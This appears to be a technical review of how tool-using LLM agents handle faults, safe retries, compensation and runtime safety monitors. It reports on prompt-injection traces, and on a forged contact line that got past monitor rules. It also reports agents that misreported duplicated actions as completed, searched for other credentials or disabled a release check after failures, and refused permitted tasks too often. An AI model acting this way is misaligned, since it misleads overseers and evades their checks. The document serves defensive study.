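Gupta scored the final state and the procedure separately. The state was correct if GitLab contained the right issue and report and nothing else had changed. Full success also required the agent to read the specified files, verify the result and return a valid answer. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent reached the correct state but did not achieve full success, usually because it had skipped required reading.

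The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the runs with no fault and neutral feedback, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state in all 32 cases with a known outcome, but achieved full success in only 17. Checking only the state would miss this shortfall, and a tester who saw only the full-success count might think that GPT-4.1 often failed to create the issue.

How an agent with fallbacks reaches its goal matters, because skipping a check, such as the status check before a bank transfer, may be harmless in one run but cause great harm in the next. The tester therefore has to examine the trace as well as the final state.

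### Faults in realistic proportions

Testing an agent with chosen faults shows how it handles each one, but not how often each occurs in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix of injected faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 projects. These projects provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. In the mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed results, and 10% are delays or missing replies. Overall, 91% of the faults are permanent. Because people are more likely to report persistent faults, Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test rather than a forecast.

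The experiment covered 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses, for 1,350 runs in all. It included runs in which the injector passed every message on unchanged, to show that the injector itself did no harm. With faults, the average score for task completion fell by 60%, from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, so a count of finished runs would have hidden most of the damage. Some tasks may have become impossible, because a permanent fault could remove the only suitable tool.

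The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. The comparison covered only two models from one family, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from size. Agents built with LangChain lost somewhat less of their score than those in the other two harnesses. But agents in one of those two encountered nearly four times as many faults per run as the LangChain agents, so worse error handling may not explain their larger loss.

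An LLM gave these scores, which can mislead. In one run, an agent with a unit-conversion tool did every conversion from memory and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. An agent that never calls its tools cannot encounter a tool fault, so it looks robust. In about an eighth of the runs with the injector switched on, no fault occurred. Excluding those runs, the score fell by 67%.

### Combined stress and confirmed fixes

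Real users also phrase the same request in different ways. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) varied the wording and the tool faults together and ran each task twice. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, both runs succeeded in 96.9% of cases under normal conditions and in 84.0% with reworded requests and frequent faults. Rate limits reduced success more than timeouts did, often because the agent abandoned the task. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could be due to chance, and both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old.

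After a developer fixes a weakness that a test exposed, a new run may succeed only because the agent happened to take another route. To check whether the fix works, *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injects the same fault before and after it. The tool records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passed, and an LLM's labels only help explain the result.

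Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4 Pro, passed 105. The weakest, which used the older Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. The others used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which are also old. All the agents had the most trouble with data that was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing. When asked for India's current population, three of the five configurations reported a 2011 census figure as current, although the response they received included the year.

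Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its score on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 with every fix Mazumder and Lia applied, because repeating a call does not update the record.

Retries also raised its results on denied permissions from 3 to 10, which is suspicious because repeating a call should not grant a permission. The likely reason is that the injector changes only one response, so the repeated call succeeds. The test therefore shows that retries work against a temporary refusal. Testing a lasting refusal requires the injector to refuse the repeated calls too.

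## Making retries safe when actions have lasting effects

An agent adds a comment to a support ticket, telling the customer that a replacement kettle will arrive on Friday. The ticket system emails every comment to the customer. The agent's request times out, and the system never responds.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, starts from a similar case and describes three responses, each of which can go wrong. If the agent sends the comment again, the customer may get the same email twice. If it assumes the comment went through, the customer may never hear about the kettle. If it stops, nobody knows whether the comment went through. A duplicate email does little harm, but an agent that has just tried to pay a refund faces the same choice.

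As with the refund agent's payments, the agent cannot tell from a timeout whether the request never arrived, took effect before the reply got lost, or is still on its way.

Agents that do a task well in normal conditions often handle a lost reply badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with the reply to a completed action removed. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they had completed in the normal run, they recovered from a lost reply only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried after an error duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

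### A stable identifier and an idempotent target

The usual remedy is for the harness to give the action an identifier, called an idempotency key, before the first attempt and to send the same key with every attempt. The ticket system stores the keys of the requests it has carried out. If a key arrives again, the system returns the original result without adding another comment. The harness can therefore resend the request until it gets a reply, and the ticket will end up with exactly one comment whatever caused the timeout.

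Some actions are safe to retry without a key. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice has the same effect as doing it once. A request to change the status from "open" to "closed" is also safe to repeat, because it changes nothing if the ticket is no longer open.

For other actions, keys work only if the target checks them. Only three of the twelve services in Sah and colleagues' main test checked them. Agents with keys always recovered on those three, but across all twelve, keys lowered the share of trials with a duplicate only from 53% to 45%. A key for each call may also not help when an action stops halfway, for instance after updating 50 of 100 tickets, unless the target can resume where it stopped.

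Targets also keep keys for only a limited time. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later would add a second comment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues therefore do not accept an expired key as grounds for a retry in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

### A record and a question to the target

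If the agent crashes, it may lose the identifier along with everything else in its memory. The harness therefore keeps an action record, or ledger, in storage that survives a crash. For the ticket, it works like this:

1. Before acting, the harness records the identifier and the comment that it is about to add.
2. It marks the entry "in flight" and sends the request.
3. When the reply arrives, it marks the entry "done".

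If the harness restarts and finds an entry still in flight, the entry records what was attempted but not what happened. The harness then checks the ticket system, a step called reconciliation. If the comment is there, the harness marks the entry as done. If the ticket system confirms that the request had no effect and can no longer have one, the harness can send it again. Otherwise the entry stays unresolved and a person must investigate.

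To test how much each of these safeguards contributes, Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses from 24 constructed cases, in which agents added alerts, updated tickets or changed the state of a case. Xu injected ten types of fault, such as a crash just after an action had taken effect, and kept a separate log at the target to count what had actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The table gives the results for each platform, which were identical.

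| Outcome | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Effect repeated after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler systems |
| Effect that the ledger never recorded as finished | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Result still unclear after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

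The last row explains the study's title. Without reconciliation, the system never repeated an effect, but it never determined whether its action had worked. The customer would have received one email, but the agent could only have reported "unknown".

In a later test with lost or delayed replies, each of the simpler systems repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 changes of state, because the target checked the old state before applying a change.

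The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest system (3 compared with 21 on Windows, and 42 compared with 319 on Linux). On Windows, the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer. That would hardly matter to an agent that waits several seconds for each model response, but it could matter to a service that handles thousands of actions a minute. Xu did not measure how much of the delay each safeguard caused.

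The safeguards also created a new way to get stuck. The full system does not mark an action as done until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. An owner has to decide in advance whether the agent should then stop or continue without the evidence.

These results show what each safeguard does, but not how often real agents would need it. Xu used the same 24 cases throughout and built the target, which supports both keys and status queries, while many real services offer neither.

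### When the target's answer is out of date

Reconciliation can mislead an agent if the original request is still on its way. For example, the agent checks a ticket, finds no comment and adds one, and then the first request arrives and adds a second.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicated an action when retrying, using 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate, nearly always with services whose search results lagged behind the actual data.

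No amount of checking can fully prevent a retry from repeating an action. Suppose an agent must be certain to finish a task within an hour even if its first request is lost. It then has to resend a lost request within that hour. If the first request is instead delayed by two hours, the agent sees exactly the same things during the first hour, so it resends and the action happens twice. To avoid this, the agent needs a known limit on the delay, a key that the target uses to reject duplicates, or a person who can find out what happened.

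Using keys was also faster than waiting. In one test, requests arrived between 40 seconds and two hours late. A harness that waited an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys, agents produced exactly one effect in 92% of runs, in about one minute. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key. In two cases, it changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Li therefore recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

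A check that cannot detect late requests, such as one that lists only completed payments, may be worse than no check. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of the affected actions. They relied on the result of a check when one was available, and duplicated about 30% of non-idempotent actions.

Automatic retries in code were the most harmful measure Li tested. They cut the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%, because the code repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem. Developers should turn such retries off for any action that is not idempotent. They also can't rely on the agent to report the damage, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect.

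### When the agent switches plans

Idempotency keys may not prevent duplicate actions when an agent switches to another plan. Suppose the refund agent's card refund times out and the agent makes a bank transfer instead. The card service would detect a repeated card refund by its key, but the bank has no record of that key, so the customer may be refunded twice.

Some systems make this worse by calculating the identifier from the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a block of time. The identifier therefore changes if the agent uses a different tool or retries in the next block of time.

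An LLM can also lose the protection without changing its plan, because it may write the same request differently the second time. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let an agent make a bank transfer, then restored the agent to a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved just before the transfer. This did not reverse the transfer. The agent then made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials without a checkpoint. None of the twelve agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that a tool's effect would happen only once.

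A better identifier would belong to the subgoal instead of the call. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, do something close to this for agents that control physical devices. In their system, an operation keeps its identity when the agent retries it, calls it through a renamed tool or uses another provider, and a revised plan cannot discard a result that is still unknown. Extending this to plans that use quite different tools, such as a card refund and a bank transfer, is an inference from their design and not something they tested. It could work as follows:

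1. When the subgoal "return the money for order 1047" arises, the harness gives it one identifier.
2. The harness records the card refund under that identifier and sends it. The call times out.
3. The agent proposes a bank transfer. The harness finds an unfinished payment under the same identifier and holds the transfer back.
4. The harness asks the card service about the refund. If the money has moved, the subgoal is complete. If the refund has definitely failed, the transfer can go ahead. If the card service can't tell, the case goes to a person.

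Here the ledger prevents the double payment, since the bank has no record of the card refund. If both routes used the same payment service, that service could also reject a second payment with the same identifier. It would then need to free the identifier after a definite failure so that it doesn't block the legitimate fallback too.

The identifier must also refer to one intended refund, not to the refund's details, because a customer may be owed $42 twice. Li, Liang and colleagues give intentional repeats separate identities. They also distinguish a retry from a repair. If a robot opened a cabinet and the door has since swung shut, the robot may repair this by opening it again, because the first attempt is known to have worked. If it is unclear whether the robot put the cup inside, it must look before retrying.

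### Offsetting actions that cannot be undone

Sometimes an action succeeds but later turns out to be unwanted. Suppose the agent reserves a kettle, marks the ticket "replacement on its way", and then finds that no courier delivers to the customer's address. It can release the kettle and set the ticket back to "open". Actions that offset earlier ones in this way are called compensation.

A saga, an idea from 1980s database research, splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of LLM agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that the system can still compensate for it much later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that *SagaLLM* relies on an LLM, which may make mistakes, to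 find the compensation for each tool. Having the developer specify each tool's compensation in advance is safer.

A compensation is itself an action, so it can time out and needs its own identifier and ledger entry. It should not start while the original request might still arrive. Otherwise the agent could release a kettle it has not yet reserved, and the late reservation would stay in place. If other steps already depend on the original action, the agent has to deal with those steps first.

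Some effects cannot be compensated. As Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out, deleting a record does not retract a message that someone has already received. Nor can an agent compensate for sending confidential data to the wrong person or deleting files that have no separate copy. A refund only partly offsets a double charge if the customer was overdrawn in the meantime.

Actions with lasting effects are safest at the end of a task, after every check has passed. *Cordon* (2026) enforces this by holding back all outside effects until it has validated the whole task, then releasing or dropping them. This does not work if a later step needs the result of an earlier effect, such as a payment reference. Support for undoing actions is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes.

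### A clean-up that deleted a database

Compensation can do more damage than the original mistake if it relies on the wrong record. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for free technical courses, gave an example in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of those it manages.

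Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left that record on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing system as missing and began to create about a hundred resources instead of the expected five or six. Grigorev stopped Terraform and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. While the agent was removing them one by one, he copied the old record across, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then suggested deleting everything with a single command, and Grigorev agreed because he hadn't noticed that the record now listed his live system.

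The command deleted the production database, and the automatic backups disappeared with it. Fortune (2026) reports that the database held years of course data. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

A missing record had caused the duplicates, and the clean-up then used a record that covered far more than them. An agent that had logged each resource it created could have limited the clean-up to that list. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, since he approved the command. He later turned on deletion protection for the database and now exports a nightly backup to storage that Terraform does not manage.

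Providers can also make deletions reversible. After another company's agent deleted a production database hosted on Railway, the cloud provider changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard already had this undo period, but the agent had called the API directly, where deletion was immediate.

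## Monitoring goals and actions while the agent runs

An undo period limits the damage after an agent has taken a wrong action. A runtime monitor can check each action before the harness carries it out, so the harness can block a violation. Unlike a proof, the monitor covers only the run in progress, but it also works when an LLM writes plans that nobody listed in advance.

### From a rule to a state machine

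Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an account. The rule is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes the account, or `¬change W verified` in temporal logic. Standard algorithms turn such a formula into a small state machine that reads the trace one event at a time. This one has three states:

- Not verified is the starting state. A successful identity check leads to Verified, and a change to the account leads to Broken. Other events have no effect.
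- Verified is permanent, because no later event can break this rule.
- Broken is permanent too, because no later event can undo the violation.

After each event the monitor gives a verdict. The rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the run keeps it, violated if every continuation breaks it, and undecided in all other cases. Here is a run in which one plan for verifying the customer fails and a fallback works:

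| Event | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a code to the customer | Not verified | Undecided |
| The customer enters a wrong code, and the plan fails | Not verified | Undecided |
| The agent falls back on asking for an order number and a postcode | Not verified | Undecided |
| Both answers match the account | Verified | Satisfied |
| The agent changes the address | Verified | Satisfied |

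The monitor has to read the results of calls as well as their names. In the second row, the agent calls an identity check, but the check fails, so the state must not change.

Suppose the agent instead falls back on an administrator's tool that changes addresses without asking for a code. The machine moves from Not verified to Broken, and the verdict becomes "violated". If the monitor checks the call before it runs, the harness can block the call, and the machine returns to Not verified because the address never changed. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built to check their contracts, likewise removes blocked calls from the monitored trace. This protection works only if the developer has listed the administrator's tool among those that count as `change`.

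The monitor also runs a separate copy of the machine for each account. A single machine would report no violation if the agent verified the holder of account 7 and then changed account 12.

The verdict on many rules stays undecided until the agent breaks them or the run ends. If an identity check expires after ten minutes, the machine goes back from Verified to Not verified, and a later change could still break the rule. Similarly, a later refund could still break the rule "no refund ever exceeds $42".

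### Why a missed goal needs a deadline

The customer's request gives a different kind of rule, a liveness property written `F changed`, which means that the agent eventually changes the address. Its monitor therefore has only two states, Waiting and Done. The verdict stays undecided until the agent makes the change or the run ends, because the agent might still succeed however many plans have failed. This monitor would never flag an agent that repeats the same failing plan forever.

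A deadline adds the missing third state. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) implements such a deadline as a countdown for driving rules. One rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the traffic light is green and nothing is in the way. The green light starts a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second long. The countdown stops when the car moves. If time runs out first, the machine enters a violation state and stays there.

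For the address change, the owner could allow 20 actions or ten minutes. A time limit needs clock signals in the event stream, because a hung agent produces no events and a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would never raise the alarm. A shorter deadline catches stuck agents sooner but also flags more slow runs that would have succeeded.

### Recording goals as well as actions

A list of tool calls does not show what the agent was trying to do. Suppose the owner allows at most three attempts at each goal, so that a fraudster cannot keep guessing. In the following session, a customer asks for changes to two accounts, and the monitor keeps a counter for each goal.

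| Event | Attempts, goal A | Attempts, goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A starts: verify the holder of account 7 | 0 | – |
| Emailed code: wrong | 1 | – |
| Retry with a new code: wrong | 2 | – |
| Fallback to a security question: right, goal A achieved | 3 | – |
| Goal B starts: verify the holder of account 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Emailed code: wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Retry with a new code: right, goal B achieved | 3 | 2 |

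Both goals stay within the limit. A monitor that received only the tool calls would have to count something else. A limit of three identity checks per session would block goal B before it began. A limit of three uses per tool would block the last code, which was correct, and would also let a fraudster try three codes and three security questions on one account. ContrAgent's list of conditions includes the number of calls to a tool in the session and the number of consecutive calls to it, but nothing about goals.

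The monitor also needs to detect when the agent drops a goal. If the agent gives up after three wrong answers and then adopts the same goal again, a counter tied to the new goal starts from zero. The owner can prevent this by tying the counter to the account. Nested goals cause a similar problem. If the agent may try "change the address" three times, and each attempt may include three attempts at "verify the customer", the customer can make up to nine guesses.

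Other rules have to hold across all fallbacks together. Suppose the policy service approves a refund of $60. The card service returns $40 and declines the rest, so the agent falls back on a bank transfer. A check on that call alone would pass a transfer of $60 because it is within the approved amount, but the customer would then have received $100. The monitor has to add up every payment made for the goal "return the money", whichever plan made it. With $40 already paid, it would block a transfer of $60 and allow one of $20. A payment that timed out should count in full until the agent finds out what happened to it.

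This total must persist after the card plan fails and end only when the goal ends. The event stream therefore has to record a failed plan and a failed goal as different events, and show when a customer withdraws a request. A bank transfer that was right while the goal was active is wrong after the agent has dropped the goal, even though the call looks the same.

Each entry in the stream therefore needs identifiers for the goal, its parent goal and the current plan, and must record whether the goal or plan has started, failed, been retried, succeeded or been dropped. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) interpreter already keeps most of this information, as does a harness that stores an LLM agent's subgoals in an explicit tree. If the subgoals exist only in the model's text, the harness has to prompt the model for them and assign the identifiers itself, because a model that could name its own goals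 could reset a counter by renaming an old goal.

Kekatos and colleagues put the recorder for their evacuation agent between the planner and the software that carries out its calls, so the monitor does not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. They also warn that when one call makes several things true at once, such as a payment going through and an order closing, recording them as successive steps makes every limit measured in steps wrong.

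### What current monitors observe and when they act

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets a developer write rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action such as slowing a car down, or have the LLM reconsider. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks the order of calls as the model writes each one. ContrAgent checks temporal contracts at each call, and ProbGuard tries to predict violations.

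| System | What it observes | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current state and the proposed action, and earlier steps if the developer's check uses them | Before an action, after a change of state, or when the agent finishes | The chosen response follows whenever a rule's conditions hold |
| Agent-C | All earlier calls and results, and selected facts from the tools' databases | After the model has written a call and before the call runs | Every call that it lets through complies with the written rules |
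| ContrAgent | Calls, results, messages, permissions and session totals | Before a call runs, and again when its result arrives | The same trace always gets the same verdict, and a reported violation is a real one under the written rules |
| ProbGuard | A few yes-or-no facts about the current state | When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold | None at the sample sizes in its experiments |

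All four can act before harm is done. In AgentSpec's tests, a household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. One rule stopped the robot from pouring water onto anything that was not on a list of objects that may get wet.

The results for agents that write programs show more of the errors. The agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged nothing in two of the 25 risk categories, because the programs did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so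 the test does not show how the rules would handle a danger that nobody had described.

ContrAgent was tested live on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, including banks, hotels and libraries. Each task either follows the procedure or asks for something the procedure forbids. The table shows the results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

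| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The monitor added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task, roughly a tenth of the delay the second LLM added. The monitor's advantage over prompting grew with the number of conditions in the procedure. When there were ten or more, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of the permitted tasks because it refused too often. With a weaker model, prompting stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

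### Agent-C's 100% conformance

One of Agent-C's rules resembles the identity check above. The agent must find the customer's account by email address before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that account. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks whether any continuation would still comply with all the rules. It does this with a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. If no continuation would comply, the verdict is "violated" and the model has to write another call.

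With an open model, Agent-C can delete the rejected call from the model's output and let the model continue from that point. It doesn't have this access to models offered only over the internet, so it has to ask the model again. Either way, no forbidden call reaches the tools. When the agent used Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 ordinary retail tasks and 50 ordinary airline tasks from τ-bench. For each part, they added 17 tasks in which a dishonest customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. With Agent-C, all five models complied with the rules in 100% of runs. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, complied in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks, 70% of the ordinary airline tasks and 24% of the retail tasks with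 a dishonest customer. It did what the dishonest customer wanted in 29% of those retail tasks.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never returns a call that breaks the written rules, so a compliance score below 100% would have meant a fault in the software. The 100% score covers only the policies that they had translated into Agent-C's language, and it doesn't measure task success. The agents completed between 35% and 80% of the ordinary tasks while complying with the rules.

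Monitoring also depends on what the trace records. Some policies require the customer's consent, and τ-bench has no tool for recording it, so Kamath and colleagues added one that writes the approval into the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it does so without the customer's consent, the trace will satisfy the rule even though the agent has broken the policy.

In the same experiments, AgentSpec reached 65% to 86% compliance on ordinary tasks with three Qwen3 models. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

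### Predicting a violation

A monitor that waits for a definite violation may act too late. A car that is about to hit another has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but braking may no longer help. ProbGuard therefore estimates how likely a violation is. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, it works as follows:

1. It reduces each situation to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away too long.
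2. From recorded runs, it counts how often each combination of facts follows each other one. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at 31 of 184 steps, or 17%.
3. From these frequencies, it calculates the chance that the robot will never reach the unsafe combination.
4. If this chance falls below a threshold, it warns the agent or stops it. With a threshold of 90%, an estimate of 86% would set off a warning.

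In tests with GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, the robot behaved unsafely in 41% of runs without ProbGuard and in 14% with warnings at the 90% threshold. When ProbGuard stopped the robot instead, the rate fell to 3%, but the robot finished few of its tasks.

The choice of threshold matters even more in the driving tests, which used conventional self-driving software rather than an LLM. At a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard gave no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 16 seconds across seven scenarios. At 70%, the longest average warning time rose to 39 seconds, but the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

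Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs for each scenario. To be 95% confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth, they would need at least 185 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 for the household ones. For some household models, they would need about 100,000.

The method also assumes that the agent's future depends only on the facts in its current state. If an agent has fallbacks and those facts leave out which plans have failed, ProbGuard will give the same estimate for a first attempt and a last resort, although the last resort may be much riskier. The developer can add the failed plans to the state, but this makes the model larger, so it needs more recorded runs.

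### Formal monitors on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well general rules work on traces that other researchers had already published, without running any agents. Their five rules require the agent to have approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or operates or reconfigures a device.

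The traces came from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text the agent reads. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. R-Judge contains both safe and unsafe records.

| Traces | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
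| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the data |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call. In another 18%, a rule fired at that call, which would still be early enough if the monitor could block the call.

The false alarms make these rules unsuitable for blocking. If ten of every 1,000 runs were successful attacks, the rules would flag seven of those attacks along with about 290 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

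The rules raise false alarms mainly because the traces contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and never speaks again, so nobody can approve a later payment, and every payment breaks the rule whether it is legitimate or not. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. τ-bench contains ordinary conversations, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules should work better there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test them on.

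More specific rules can also reduce false alarms. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to recipients who had never appeared in the customer's account data, false alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the same change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

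In STAC, all 136 missed attacks ended in an action that none of the five rules covered, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. Four separate monitoring programs flagged the same 347 chains, so the misses did not come from a software error. In R-Judge, most of the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, which rules about types of action cannot detect.

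ContrAgent did much better on the same R-Judge records. It caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct, but its rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks. On AgentDojo, it would have cut the rate of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3% with hardly any false alarms. However, it decided which recipients were legitimate by using the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a real monitor would not have. An owner's results will therefore probably fall somewhere between those of the two studies, depending on how closely the rules fit the agent's work.

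### Forged events, unwritten rules and short memories

A monitor depends on its record of events, and an attacker may be able to write to that record. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text the agent had read, formatted like an account or address book entry, that listed the attacker as a known contact. The line cleared 94% of the bank payments and 99% of the emails that the more specific rules had flagged. They then changed the rules to trust a name only if it came from the reply to a lookup the agent had made. The forged line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past this check.

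Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve facts about each event in a trace, including its time, the recipient, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. None of the three benchmarks records times, so rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could be tested only on invented logs. The twelve facts do not include the agent's goal, so a limit on attempts per goal would need a thirteenth.

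Some harm involves no suspicious event. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% led to no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to give the attacker's answer in its reply.

Missing rules caused more undetected violations than misread events did. When Xiao and colleagues applied their SOPBench rules to 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, the monitor caught 75.1%. With perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, it caught 75.4%. Almost all of the runs it still missed broke requirements that the rules did not cover.

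In their review, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in LLM agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Agent-C and ContrAgent can also relate a call to anything earlier in the same session. But ContrAgent's counters reset with each session, so a fraudster who has used up three guesses can start a new conversation and try again, unless the owner stores the count with the customer's account.

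## Deciding what happens after a monitor intervenes

After a monitor blocks an action, the agent still has its goal. An agent with fallbacks tries another action when one fails, and it can treat a forbidden payment much like an outage of the payment service. Suppose the policy service has approved a $60 refund and the monitor blocks a $100 transfer. The agent may correct the amount, or it may look for a route that the monitor does not cover.

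Ordinary failures can lead an agent to overstep its limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One agent began searching for other credentials after a login error. When a check before a software release failed, another agent tried again with the check turned off.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how blocking affects whole tasks. They gave two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three designs, making 2,970 runs:

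- In the baseline, the model proposes an action and the harness carries it out.
- In Triad, the same model also plans each step and checks each proposed action for general correctness. If the check rejects an action, the model receives the reason and proposes another.
- Triad-Safety adds the company's policy rules to the instructions for the check.

After three rejections in one turn, the harness carried out the last proposal anyway.

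The main measure is the safe success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal without breaking any rule. If an agent reaches the goal in 40 of 100 runs and breaks a rule in 30 of those 40, its success rate is 40% and its safe success rate is 10%. The table gives the success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

| Model and tasks | Baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
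| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
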